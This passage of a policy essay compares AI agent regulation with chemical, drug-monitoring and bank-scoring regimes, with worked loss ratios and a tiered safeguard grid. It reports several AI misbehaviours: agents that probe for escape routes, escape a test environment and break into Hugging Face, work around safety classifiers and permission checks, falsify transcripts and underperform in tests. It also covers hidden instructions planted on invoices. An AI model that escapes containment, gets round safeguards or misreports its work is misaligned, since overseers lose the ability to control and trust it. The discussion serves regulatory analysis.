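However, an AI agent, unlike a chemical, can look for ways to escape containment. OpenAI's agents spent weeks probing for ways out of their test environment before they broke into Hugging Face. A developer's statement that it has contained a model is therefore weaker evidence than a chemical company's statement that it has contained a chemical. Outsiders would have to test the isolation by having a capable agent try to escape, and the exemption should end at the first confirmed escape.

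### Adding up the hazards at one site

REACH mainly assesses one substance at a time, although people may encounter many. The Commission has considered a "mixture assessment factor", which would tighten the limits on individual substances to account for combined exposure. According to National Law Review's *Is the Mixture Assessment Factor Still on the REACH Agenda?*, the Commission drew attention to research supporting the idea in August 2026, but EU law doesn't require it.

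The EU's Seveso III Directive (2012) already adds up hazards for industrial sites. It takes its name from the Italian town where a chemical plant released a toxic cloud in 1976. The directive sets threshold quantities for dangerous substances, and a site's operator divides the amount of each substance it may hold at one time, *q*, by that substance's threshold, *Q*:

*q*₁/*Q*₁ + *q*₂/*Q*₂ + … ≥ 1

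If the sum reaches 1, stricter duties apply, including a detailed safety report and an emergency plan. The higher threshold is 25 tonnes for chlorine and 200 tonnes for anhydrous ammonia. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia is below both thresholds, but its sum is 15/25 + 100/200 = 1.1, so the stricter duties apply. Operators calculate separate sums for health hazards, fire and explosion hazards, and environmental hazards.

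Seveso's thresholds are based on how much of a substance a site could hold at once, while REACH's are based on how much a company makes or imports in a year. A regulator might want both kinds of measure for AI agents. The number of payments agents make in a year helps predict routine losses, but the most money they could transfer in an hour indicates how much an attacker could steal before anyone intervened.

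### A ratio for payment agents

An agent's capability and tendency together determine the hazard, while its actions, their reversibility and its permissions determine exposure. A regulator could combine hazard and exposure for a payment agent as follows, using invented numbers.

A laboratory first tests how often the agent sends money to the wrong account, which depends on whether it can recognise a bad invoice and whether it tends to check. The laboratory finds an error rate of one payment in 10,000. The regulator then decides to tolerate $50,000 a week in permanent losses from one provider's agents. Dividing that loss by the error rate gives a limit of $500 million a week on payments that nobody could recover. This limit corresponds to the safe level for a chemical.

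Next, the provider estimates exposure. Its agents send three million payments a week without human approval. The payments average $400, and banks can't recover 30% of the money when something goes wrong. That makes $360 million:

ratio = $360 million ÷ $500 million = 0.72

If the number of payments doubles, the ratio rises to 1.44. A 24-hour hold that cuts the unrecoverable share from 30% to 10% then lowers the ratio to 0.48. A model that makes half as many mistakes would halve the ratio. The company can therefore use the ratio to compare a safeguard on use with an improvement to the agent.

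Permissions matter most in the worst case. If the agent can send up to $2,000 per payment without approval, the regulator can repeat the calculation assuming every payment is that large. With the original three million payments and no hold, the ratio is 3.6. Lowering the cap to $500 reduces the ratio to 0.9.

The ratio is the expected loss divided by a tolerable loss, so it adds no new evidence about the agent. It is useful because the regulator must state what loss it will accept in order to calculate it, and because ratios can be added. Suppose a company has separate agents for suppliers, wages and refunds, with ratios of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, all measured against the same limit on the company's losses. Each agent passes on its own, but their ratios add up to 1.2, which is over the limit of 1. As under Seveso, other kinds of harm, such as leaked medical records, would need a separate sum.

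The provider must base the ratio on how people actually use the agent. Suppose the agents send six million payments a week and the provider reports a ratio of 0.72 because it assumes that customers approve half of them. If customers have switched off approval, the true ratio is 1.44. This is the same mistake as assuming in a chemical assessment that the extractor fan works.

However low the ratio was, the agent would still need a separate listing if a capability evaluation found that it could launder money.

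### No dose-response curve and no natural safe level

Toxicologists can plot a dose-response curve for a chemical by giving groups of animals increasing doses and measuring the effects. Misdirected payments follow a similar pattern, since twice as many payments usually mean twice as many mistakes. Adding permissions doesn't raise the risk steadily like this. An agent can't leak customer records if it can read them but can't send anything out, or if it can send emails but can't read the records. An agent with both permissions can leak all of the company's customer records.

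A regulator therefore can't predict the effect of a new permission from the effects of earlier ones. Ten tools give 1,013 combinations of two or more, so a laboratory couldn't test them all thoroughly. It would have to focus on combinations that complete a known route to harm, and might miss routes that nobody has identified yet.

The solvent's safe level of 2 milligrams came from an experiment, though dividing by 100 involved judgement. The agent's safe level, $50,000 of tolerable losses, is a choice about what society will accept, and no experiment could produce it. For an agent that could help someone release a pandemic virus, there is no sensible number to choose.

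Chemical regulators deal with some hazards that have no known safe level. For example, some substances that cause cancer by damaging DNA may carry a small risk at any dose. ECHA publishes a practical guide to assessing substances for which nobody can establish a threshold. A company that wants authorisation for such a substance has to show that the benefits to society outweigh the risk and that no suitable alternative exists, because it can't rely on keeping exposure below a safe level.

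The same test would work for some agent permissions. If a developer wanted to give its payment agent full control of a browser, it would have to show that a direct connection to the bank, limited to approved payees, couldn't do the job. The test is harder to apply to a model's general abilities. A cleaning company can replace a toxic solvent, but a developer may not be able to remove an agent's ability to commit fraud without also making it worse at detecting fraud.

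### Attackers and updates

Ordinary chemical accidents are unintentional. But criminals look for chemicals they can make into explosives, and a separate EU law largely bans sales of the strongest ones to the public. With AI agents, it matters much more often who is using them, because an attacker can choose exactly the situation in which an agent fails.

Suppose a hidden instruction on an invoice makes the payment agent pay the wrong account 1% of the time, compared with 0.01% for ordinary invoices. If attackers put the instruction on one invoice in 100, the overall error rate roughly doubles, and the ratio rises from 0.72 to about 1.43, even though the agent and the number of payments haven't changed. If the attackers also choose the largest invoices and quickly move the money beyond the banks' reach, the true ratio is even higher. A laboratory should therefore also measure the error rate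 under attack, and the regulator should use that rate unless there is good evidence that attacks are rare.

Updates to an AI agent make old evidence about it unreliable. A chemical's properties stay the same from year to year, although scientists may learn more about them. Under REACH, a new registrant can use earlier studies if the previous registrants give permission and it shows that its substance is the same as theirs, including its purity and impurities. A payment agent becomes a different agent when its maker switches the model, and a new tool or new instructions can matter just as much. Each ratio should therefore specify the exact version that the laboratory tested and lapse when the agent changes in a way that could affect the result.

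Even for chemicals, regulators struggle to keep hazard classifications up to date. National Law Review's *Inclusion of Over a Hundred Endocrine Disruptors and PBT/vPvB Substances* reports that the European Commission missed a June 2026 deadline for adding substances already identified as hazardous under other EU rules to its list of binding classifications. Some companies may have newer data suggesting that their substances don't belong on the list. Companies would probably have 18 months to comply once the change takes effect, and an AI agent's developer could replace its model several times in that period.

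## Monitoring medicines after approval

Medicine regulators require far more evidence before a product goes on sale than chemical regulators do, but they still expect to miss some harms. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein et al., 2026) reports that about 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that earlier trials didn't reveal. Regulators therefore keep collecting evidence for as long as a drug is on sale.

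### The rule of three

Suppose 3,000 patients take a new drug in trials and none of them has liver failure. The drug could still cause liver failure in one patient in 1,000, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing no cases among 3,000 patients. If ten million people later took the drug, 10,000 of them would have liver failure at that rate.

If a harm affects a proportion *p* of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. As *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* explains, setting this chance to 5% gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

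upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

Drug safety specialists call this approximation the rule of three. It also gives the 0.3% bound mentioned earlier for a payment agent that handles 1,000 test invoices without a mistake. A tester would need three million error-free runs to show that the agent misdirects fewer than one payment in a million.

The rule assumes independent trials. A tester who runs an agent 30 times on each of 100 invoices has 3,000 runs. But if the agent always treats a given invoice the same way, the repeats add no information, and the bound is 3% instead of 0.1%. Trials of fluoride varnish had a similar problem, because many children had several treatments. No child was harmed, so the data couldn't show how strongly results within one child were correlated. *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials* therefore calculates the bound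 for assumed correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. For the 100 invoices, a correlation of 0.5 would make the 3,000 runs equivalent to about 194 independent ones, giving a bound of 1.55%.

The trials must also resemble real use. *Using clinical trial data and linked administrative health data* found that trials of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, gave patients with heart disease little opportunity to take part. Yet among Western Australians aged 65 and over who took arthritis medicines in 2000, 68.8% also took medicines for heart or circulatory disease. Similarly, tests on three thousand clean, typed invoices would provide little evidence about an agent that receives photographs of crumpled ones.

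The rule works best for harms so unusual that a single case stands out. It works less well for heart attacks, which also happen to people who aren't taking the drug. If three of 3,000 patients on a placebo have a heart attack and six of 3,000 on the drug do, the drug may have doubled the risk, but chance alone would split nine heart attacks at least that unevenly about half the time.

### From a report to a withdrawal

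Monitoring starts with individual reports. *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, by Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, describes how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires manufacturers to report serious side effects and accepts voluntary reports from doctors and patients. A report requires only a suspicion that the drug was the cause. One report rarely proves anything, because people who take medicines are often already ill. Analysts therefore look for a signal, which is a reaction reported unusually often with one drug.

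A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio. Let *a* be the number of reports that link the drug to the reaction, and *b* the number of other reports about the drug. Let *c* and *d* be the same two numbers for all other drugs:

proportional reporting ratio = [*a*/(*a* + *b*)] ÷ [*c*/(*c* + *d*)]

Suppose the FDA has 2,000 reports about a painkiller, and 60 of them (3%) mention liver failure. Among 400,000 reports about other drugs, 4,000 (1%) mention it. The ratio of these percentages is 3. Under one widely used rule, a possible side effect gets a closer look when the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

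The ratio doesn't measure how often the reaction happens. If patients reported another 4,000 upset stomachs, liver failure would fall to 1% of the painkiller's reports and the ratio would fall to 1, even though just as many people would have liver failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance advises against using reporting rates to estimate a side effect's frequency.

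A signal therefore needs confirmation from a study with a comparison group. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes such a study of an emergency painkiller. If none of 1,250 patients had developed liver problems, the rule of three would have put the rate below 2.4 per 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 liver problems even without the drug, so they added a comparison group of patients who had received other treatment.

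If the study confirms the harm, a regulator can add a line to the label, require a stronger warning, restrict who may take the drug, or withdraw it. Starting with the mildest step can waste time. *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004*, a statement to the Senate Finance Committee by a senior FDA drug safety scientist, gives the example of Rezulin, a diabetes drug that caused liver failure. It left the British market in December 1997 but stayed on sale in the United States until March 2000. Graham says the FDA relied on milder measures in the meantime, long after the evidence showed they didn't work.

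### Reports that never arrive

Most side effects are never reported to a regulator. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, in which a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Even severe side effects aren't reliably reported. According to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, Canada's monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. But one Australian hospital reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions to drugs.

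This variation makes it hard to correct for missing reports. Sixty reports would mean 1,500 cases if people report 4% of them, but only 84 if they report 71.6%. A trigger set at a fixed number of reports could therefore fire because a newspaper story prompted more people to report, or fail to fire because people had given up reporting.

One way to estimate underreporting is to look for harm directly. *Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compared the side effects people reported per 10,000 daily doses sold with those an active study found per 10,000 doses used. An auditor could do the same for a payment agent. If the auditor finds four wrong payments in every 10,000 and customers report one, three quarters of the wrong payments go unreported.

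Another remedy is to protect people who report problems. Pilots can report near misses to a system that NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Gailmard and colleagues list its protections, which include immunity from some enforcement actions, such as suspension of a pilot's certificate. An engineer who sees an agent get past a network block has similar reasons to keep quiet, and might report it if given similar protections.

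### Counting the people exposed

Even if every case were reported, the reports would not show how many people took the drug. A thousand cases of liver failure among 200,000 users is a rate of one in 200, but among 20 million users it is one in 20,000.

In 2007 Congress told the FDA to build a system that would look for harm without waiting for reports. The system, Sentinel, uses insurance claims and health records to count how many people took a drug and how many of them later fell ill. Suppose it finds 150 heart attacks in a year among 50,000 users of one painkiller, and 75 among 50,000 similar patients on another. The first drug would appear to carry twice the risk of the second. If the FDA had relied on doctors' reports and doctors reported only 6% of cases, it would have received about nine reports of those 150 heart attacks and could not have told whether that number was unusually high.

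Insurers and health systems keep their own records, run the FDA's query and return totals. A financial regulator could do the same for agents without pooling anyone's account records. It could ask every large bank how many agent payments customers had disputed, and ask agent providers how many payments appear in their usage telemetry. Banks would first need a reliable way to tell which payments came from agents.

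Gailmard and colleagues note that Sentinel began with a narrow set of harms and expanded later. The same approach seems sensible for AI agents, since some harms, such as disputed payments, are much easier to define than others, such as bad advice.

### Vioxx

The FDA approved Vioxx in May 1999 as a painkiller that was easier on the stomach than older drugs. According to Graham, a Merck study before approval had found nearly seven times the usual risk of heart attack, but the label did not include this finding. The study was small, and Merck later pointed out that it already had a larger trial, VIGOR, under way.

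The VIGOR trial compared high-dose Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in 8,076 people with rheumatoid arthritis. *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* reports that Vioxx roughly halved serious damage to the digestive system. But according to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, 0.5% of the patients on Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% on naproxen. That is about 20 heart attacks against four, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Because VIGOR had no placebo group, Merck could argue that naproxen had prevented heart attacks and Vioxx hadn't caused any.

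The results appeared in November 2000. *Socio-historical analysis of the social importance of pharmacovigilance* says that scientists urged the FDA to request further safety trials, but the agency required only precautions on the label. The label changed in April 2002. Graham says the change had no effect on how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

In August 2004, Graham's study of patient records found that the risk of heart attack and sudden death was 3.7 times as high on high-dose Vioxx as on the rival drug Celebrex, and 1.5 times as high on the low dose. The next month, a Merck trial called APPROVe ruled out the naproxen explanation because it compared Vioxx with a placebo. Patients on Vioxx had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and related events per 100 patients per year, compared with 0.78 on placebo. The difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. Merck withdrew the drug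 on 30 September 2004, almost four years after the VIGOR results came out. Withdrawal was far easier than it would be for an AI agent that had replaced a company's clerks, because patients could switch to other painkillers.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. Graham's study put the excess at nearly 28,000 heart attacks and sudden deaths in the United States, a figure he calls extremely conservative. Applying the risks from Merck's trials, he got 88,000 to 139,000, and he thinks 30–40% of these people died, or roughly 26,000 to 56,000. He also cites another estimate of up to 160,000 heart attacks and strokes. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* accepts about 100,000 heart attacks but puts the deaths at about 10,000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues applied the excess risk in APPROVe to all 80 million users and suggest there could have been 1.3 million extra cases worldwide.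 That is probably too high, because many people take a painkiller for much less time than the patients in that trial did.

Moslemzadeh and colleagues also asked how soon British health records could have revealed the danger. They compared each patient's use of Vioxx in the three months before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This method showed a clear association with two years of data, in 2001. A second method, which compared these patients with others of similar age and sex, needed three years. The two methods gave different estimates of the overall increase in risk, 83% and 18%, and the researchers knew in advance which drug and which illnesses to examine. Still, this evidence didn't depend on a comparison with naproxen, so it could have weakened Merck's explanation three years before APPROVe did.

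Hospital totals also changed, though they are a cruder indicator because they can't show which drugs the patients had taken. *The Tell-Tale Heart* found that hospital stays for heart attacks rose 18.5% while Vioxx was on sale and closely followed prescriptions of Vioxx and Celebrex. Stays for appendicitis and pneumonia showed no such pattern.

The FDA had a strong signal in 2000, but no rule specified how it should respond to a fivefold risk. Graham blames the agency's structure, because the office that approved a drug also decided whether to act against it. He adds that this office wanted 95% certainty of harm before acting, which he compares to refusing an umbrella when the chance of rain is 80%. An AI company has a similar conflict of interest when it judges whether its own released model has become too dangerous, and it also has revenue at stake.

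### Incident reports for AI

AI developers now have reporting duties too, though only for serious incidents.

| | What developers report | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, serious cybersecurity breaches and disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches, 10 for deaths, 15 for other serious harm |
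| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |

The EU's voluntary Code is closest to drug monitoring because it calls for a report when there is a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that New York and Illinois share California's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. They object that developers have to report a deceptive model only if the incident shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even though reports are meant to help determine whether the risk has increased. They conclude that the three states' laws arguably didn't cover the Hugging Face break-in.

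OpenAI disclosed its role anyway on 21 July, the day after it found the evidence and sooner than any of the deadlines would have required. The disclosure left out many details, such as how hard the test environment was to escape. A report under SB 53 might have left them out too, because it needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use. It doesn't have to include the number of actions the agents took, so California couldn't calculate a rate from it.

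Arnold and Llerena would require brief reports of a much wider range of events, including unexpected behaviour and security failures that harmed nobody. Gailmard and colleagues would start with mandatory reports of a few severe kinds of incident and leave the rest voluntary, because too many poor reports can make the important ones hard to find. Under-reporting in medicine is a reason to doubt that voluntary reports would cover the rest. But a provider whose agents misdirect 100 payments a day shouldn't have to report each one separately. It could send a monthly total for ordinary mistakes and separate reports only for serious incidents such as break-ins.

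None of this stops an attack in progress. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) warns against confusing incident reporting with incident response, since a system designed for one may work poorly for the other. A regulator can learn from a report that arrives after 15 days, but a company under attack needs a phone call within the hour.

A federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would displace the incident-reporting rules of all three states. *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*, a commentary on the bill, warns that the Act's ban on state rules would remain in force even if a court struck down the federal duties that replace them.

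### Incidents beyond frontier models

These laws put the duty on the developers of the most advanced models, but an agent can cause harm without using one. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, an October 2026 memo responding to the RAISE Act, Matias and Zhang argue that thresholds based on training compute can't account for agents. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools and the setting it works in. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed in June that models anyone can run locally could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

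Suppose an accounting firm downloads a free model and builds a payment agent on it, and the agent sends 500 payments to the wrong accounts. The model's developer never learns of it, and the firm has no duty to report it under the RAISE Act. Matias and Zhang want reporting to cover the whole supply chain, which would include the firm and perhaps its bank. Regulators would get several reports of the same incident, so they would need a shared reference number or some other way to match the reports.

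The memo also calls for standards for reporting incidents and analysing them afterwards. Without a standard, one company might count the 500 payments as a single incident and another as 500. Matias and Zhang add that the RAISE Act gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting. They recommend infrastructure that makes reports easier to file, and strong rules on conflicts of interest. Easier reporting would help a small accounting firm most. It would do less for a company that stays silent because it fears a lawsuit. That company would need some protection like that given to pilots.

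### Where agents differ from drugs

As with chemicals, evidence about a drug accumulates over the years, but evidence about an agent may stop applying after each update. Suppose a small company's agents make 100,000 payments a month and the maker replaces the model every three months. Each version makes 300,000 payments, so even if none goes wrong, the error rate could still be as high as one in 100,000 by the rule of three. A provider with a million payments a day reaches the same bound in about seven hours. Updates are therefore a problem mainly for small deployments and for harms that are very rare or slow to appear. If a harm took 18 months to appear, as in APPROVe, the maker might have replaced the model six times by then.

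Causes are also harder to assign. When a payment goes wrong, the fault may lie with the model, a tool, the customer's instructions or an attacker. Unlike doctors, investigators can run the same version on the same case again, but a fault that occurs once in 10,000 runs has only a 1% chance of appearing in 100 replays. The record may also be unreliable. Matias and Zhang warn that reinforcement learning gives models an incentive to mislead investigators, and METR has found agents falsifying parts of their transcripts.

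Pharmacies and insurers know how many people take a drug, but AI companies keep most usage totals secret. If reports of an AI agent making wrong payments rise from 50 to 100 a month, a regulator without those totals can't tell whether the agent got worse or its use doubled.

The most serious difference is that agents can all fail at once. Vioxx harmed people one at a time over five years, which left time to investigate. A bad model update could misdirect payments at thousands of companies on the same day, before anyone had read a report. The proportional reporting ratio might not reveal the cause either. If ten companies' agents share the faulty model and wrong payments make up 30% of the reports about each, the ratio for each agent is 1.

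The rule of three also gives much less reassurance about mass failures, because each day counts as only one independent trial, however many payments are made. A hundred days without a mass failure rule out only a daily chance above 3%, and a 3% chance would mean about 11 mass failures a year. Adding more customers wouldn't lower that bound, because they would all share the same 100 days.

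## Combining capability and breadth of use in tiered safeguards

Testing before release and monitoring afterwards each catch harms that the other misses, so a regulator would usually want both. It then needs a rule for turning measurements of capability and breadth of use into one set of safeguards. The simplest rules trigger safeguards when either measurement crosses its threshold, or only when both do. A regulator could also multiply the two scores, or set a minimum level of protection based on capability and add to it as use grows.

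### Three agents and four rules

Three hypothetical agents illustrate how the rules differ. A security agent looks for flaws in banks' software for 40 customers. It breaks into a well-defended test bank in 45% of runs and takes about 1,000 external actions a week, meaning actions that change something outside the agent. A bill-paying agent makes ten million payments a week for five million people. It breaks into the test bank in 1% of runs, but it sends one payment in 10,000 to the wrong account. An office agent has as many users and takes as many external actions as the bill-paying agent, and it breaks into the test bank at the same rate as the security agent.

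The thresholds are a 20% success rate at break-ins and five million outside actions a week. The product is the success rate, in percentage points, times the number of actions.

| Rule | Security agent | Bill agent | Office agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either threshold | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |
| Both thresholds | Nothing | Nothing | Safeguards |
| Product | 45,000 | 10 million | 450 million |
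| Capability minimum plus additions for use | Limits on who gets access | Checks on routine mistakes | Both, and a limit on growth |

Requiring an agent to cross both thresholds keeps false alarms and costs low, but it misses a security agent that a single customer could use to rob a bank, as well as the bill agent's 1,000 misdirected payments a week. Capability and use contribute to different dangers, so a low reading on one is little reason to doubt a high reading on the other. Waiting for two positive results makes sense when both tests measure the same danger.

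If an agent has to meet only one of the thresholds, the rule covers all three agents but applies the same safeguards to each. Safeguards strict enough for the security agent would require five million people to pass a background check before paying their gas bills, but ones light enough for bill payment would hardly hinder someone using the security agent to rob a bank. The rule also does not cover an agent just below both thresholds, with an 18% success rate and 4.8 million actions a week.

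Multiplying capability by use works well for routine losses, as with the chemical-style ratio for payment agents, but it badly underrates the security agent. Changing the scale for use can reverse the ranking of the security agent and the bill agent. If the regulator adds one point for each tenfold increase in use, 1,000 actions score 3 and ten million score 7, so the security agent's product is 135 and the bill agent's is 7. Nobody has evidence for choosing one scale over the other. On either scale, an agent with no outside use could score zero, even though the research model that broke into Hugging Face had no customers.

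The fourth rule avoids these problems because low use can't reduce the minimum safeguards that an agent's capability requires. A regulator could get most of the benefit from two separate triggers, each with its own response. Combining them matters mainly for the office agent. If one user in a million would attempt a severe attack, as in the earlier example, there is a 99% chance that the office agent's five million users include at least one who would. That agent needs stronger protection than a capable agent with few users or a popular agent with little ability, and it needs that protection before its use grows further.

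### A grid of safeguards

The grid below turns the fourth rule into specific safeguards. All its numbers are illustrative. Each cell also includes everything in the cells to its left.

| Success in break-in tests | Under 100,000 outside actions a week | 100,000 to 5 million | Over 5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Incident reporting | Monitoring | Human approval of irreversible actions, yearly outside audit |
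| 5% to 20% | Incident reporting, monitoring, identity checks | Human approval of irreversible actions | Yearly outside audit, growth of at most 20% a month |
| Over 20%, or the developer can't rule it out | Incident reporting, monitoring, identity checks, dangerous functions for vetted customers only, human approval of irreversible actions, outside audit before release | Yearly outside audit, growth of at most 10% a month | Outside audit every quarter, no new customers until the agent passes the latest one |

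The security agent belongs in the bottom left cell, the bill agent in the top right and the office agent in the bottom right. Ordinary users can still use the office agent to manage their email, but only vetted customers can use it to test a bank's defences.

Approval remains practical for a popular agent if only irreversible actions require it and each user approves the actions taken for them. If 5% of the office agent's ten million weekly actions are irreversible, users would have to make 500,000 approvals a week, or an average of one per user every ten weeks.

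With growth capped at 10% a month, use at most roughly triples in a year, instead of growing eightfold as in the earlier example, so a regulator that needs a year to respond can wait longer before it acts.

A real grid would need separate tests for other dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, and the agent's most dangerous result would decide its row. The columns would also need to be based on more than the number of actions, because a company treasurer's agent can move a lot of money in a few transfers. The regulator could add limits for the other measures suggested for the payroll company, such as the number of people affected, and use whichever measure puts the agent furthest to the right.

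Even then, the grid would miss some risks. An agent that deliberately underperforms in tests could end up in too low a row. Fifty small providers whose agents share a model might each stay in the left column, although all their agents could fail at once. The regulator would therefore have to add up use by model as well as by provider. The grid also doesn't measure how much customers depend on an agent.

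### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic already varies safeguards by audience for its most capable model. In September 2026 it released a single model in two forms, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the two have identical weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Fable is available to everyone and has safeguards that block some high-risk tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those fields, and only vetted people and organisations get direct access to it. Anthropic had released their predecessors, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in the same way in June.

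The model's abilities determined the minimum protection. Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model couldn't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. For Mythos, it vets customers in place of some of the blocking.

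Anthropic also gives more customers some of Mythos's abilities without direct access. Every Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, a product that runs on Mythos 5.1, scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The product's narrow purpose and the human review both limit what an unvetted customer can do with the model. A provider of a capable agent could similarly offer a restricted version to more people.

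The arrangement still inconveniences ordinary users. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch, but its safeguards are more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic chose these safeguards before release, based on who would have access, so the case supports a capability minimum better than it supports adding safeguards as use grows. But the extent of use matters too. During internal use, Anthropic found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, usually to finish a user's task, in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored. At ten million responses a week, that rate could mean up to 1,000 cases.

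### Separating what an agent can do from what it may do

Some companies already give agents less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a framework for ExxonMobil, where they work. It rates capability from C1, a model that returns a result when someone calls it, to C5, an agent that could run an entire operation. A second scale rates permitted autonomy from A1, where a person starts every task, to A5, where people only set policies. An agent's capability sets the highest autonomy it may have, so a C3 agent can get at most A3. Reviewers then lower the autonomy until they consider the risk acceptable.

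One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. Reviewers rated it C4 but allowed it only A3, which means a person supervises it and approves the most consequential repairs. An unchecked repair could corrupt other data. Another system, rated C3, helps engineers who review about 20,000 oilfield reports a year. It is allowed only A2, so it can give advice but can't act on it. Its conclusions are hard to check, and nobody can undo a mistake about equipment size once the equipment is down a well.

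Capability has opposite effects in this framework and the grid. ExxonMobil gives an agent less freedom if its abilities are poor, because it would make mistakes, while the grid requires stricter safeguards if an agent's abilities are dangerous, because someone could misuse them. Both rules are sensible, and the bill agent's lack of skill at breaking into banks isn't by itself a reason to give it more freedom. The two ExxonMobil systems show that reviewers can apply the scales in practice, but not that doing so reduces accidents.

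Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, also use two scales, one for how much an agent does without a person and one for what its tools and data let it affect. They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. Approval makes a mistaken payment less likely but doesn't make the money easier to recover. In their view, an agent that reads new laws and posts summaries internally can work almost alone because it can't change any official record, while an agent that submits final documents or makes payments needs closer supervision.

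They also distinguish a checkpoint, where an agent always stops for a person, from escalation, where the agent decides when to ask. The approvals in the grid should be checkpoints, because an agent fooled by hidden instructions on an invoice may see no reason to ask anyone.

### How regulators score the largest banks

Bank regulators have combined several measurements into graded requirements for years. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, scores large banks by how much damage their failure could do. The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* gives equal weight to five categories: size, cross-border activity, connections with other financial firms, complexity, and how hard it would be for others to replace the bank's services. Most categories contain several indicators, which the Committee scores like this:

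indicator score = bank's amount ÷ total for all banks in the sample × 10,000

In a worked example from the Basel Committee's 2019 version of the standard, an invented bank has €2 trillion of the sample's €80 trillion in total exposures, which gives it 250 points for size. It also gets 208 for connections, 500 for services that are hard to replace, 392 for complexity and 63 for cross-border activity. The five scores average 283.

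A bank with at least 130 points must hold extra capital, which is money from its shareholders that can absorb losses. In the United States, the Federal Reserve's *Regulatory Capital Rule (Regulation Q)* (2026) starts this extra capital at 1% of the bank's assets, weighted by risk, and raises it by half a percentage point for every 100 points of score, up to 2.5%. Scores above 529 require 3.5%. The invented bank would need 1.5%. An earlier Basel Committee publication describes a top band that contained no banks when the Committee created it and was meant to discourage banks from growing into it. The growth caps in the grid serve the same purpose much more directly.

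The weights in such a score are partly a matter of choice. The invented bank's raw score for services that are hard to replace was 837, but the Committee caps this category at 500 because the category was affecting the results more than intended. Without the cap, the bank's total would be 350 and its extra capital would be 2%.

The score deliberately leaves out how likely a bank is to fail, so it is a good precedent for combining several measures of exposure, such as payments, permissions and dependence on one model, but not for adding capability to the same average. A bank with 500 points in one category and 30 in each of the others would average 124 and fall below the cutoff. Supervisors can still add such a bank to the list, but are expected to do so only rarely. If a regulator averaged an agent's scores in the same way, an agent with an extreme ability could fall below the cutoff because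 it had few users.

### Banks that shrink in December

Many of the indicators measure a bank's position only on the last day of its financial year, so banks have a reason to cut back shortly beforehand, a practice called window dressing. Naylor, Corrias and Welz (2024), in *Banks' window-dressing of the G-SIB framework*, studied 70 of the largest banks between 2010 and 2022. They compared banks near the edge of a scoring band, which gain most from a slightly lower score, with banks further from an edge, before and after the rules took effect in 2016.

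Naylor and colleagues attribute about half of the year-end drop in derivatives traded directly between parties to the scoring rules. This amounts to €30 trillion, or around 5% of the global total, measured by the face value of the contracts, which is far more than the money at risk. These derivatives make up only 6.67% of a bank's score, so even a small part of a composite score can affect behaviour. The evidence was weaker for repos, a form of short-term borrowing. They also cite an estimate that year-end reductions gave up to 13 banks lower capital requirements between 2014 and 2020, and that three of these banks avoided designation.

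In *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*, the Financial Services Forum, an association of large American banks, questions whether window dressing explains the pattern. Three financial industry groups, GFMA, IIF and ISDA, say that calculating daily or monthly averages would be a significant operational challenge and recommend quarter-end figures instead. Their members would bear the costs of a stricter method, but the workload objection is plausible for figures that banks still compile partly by hand.

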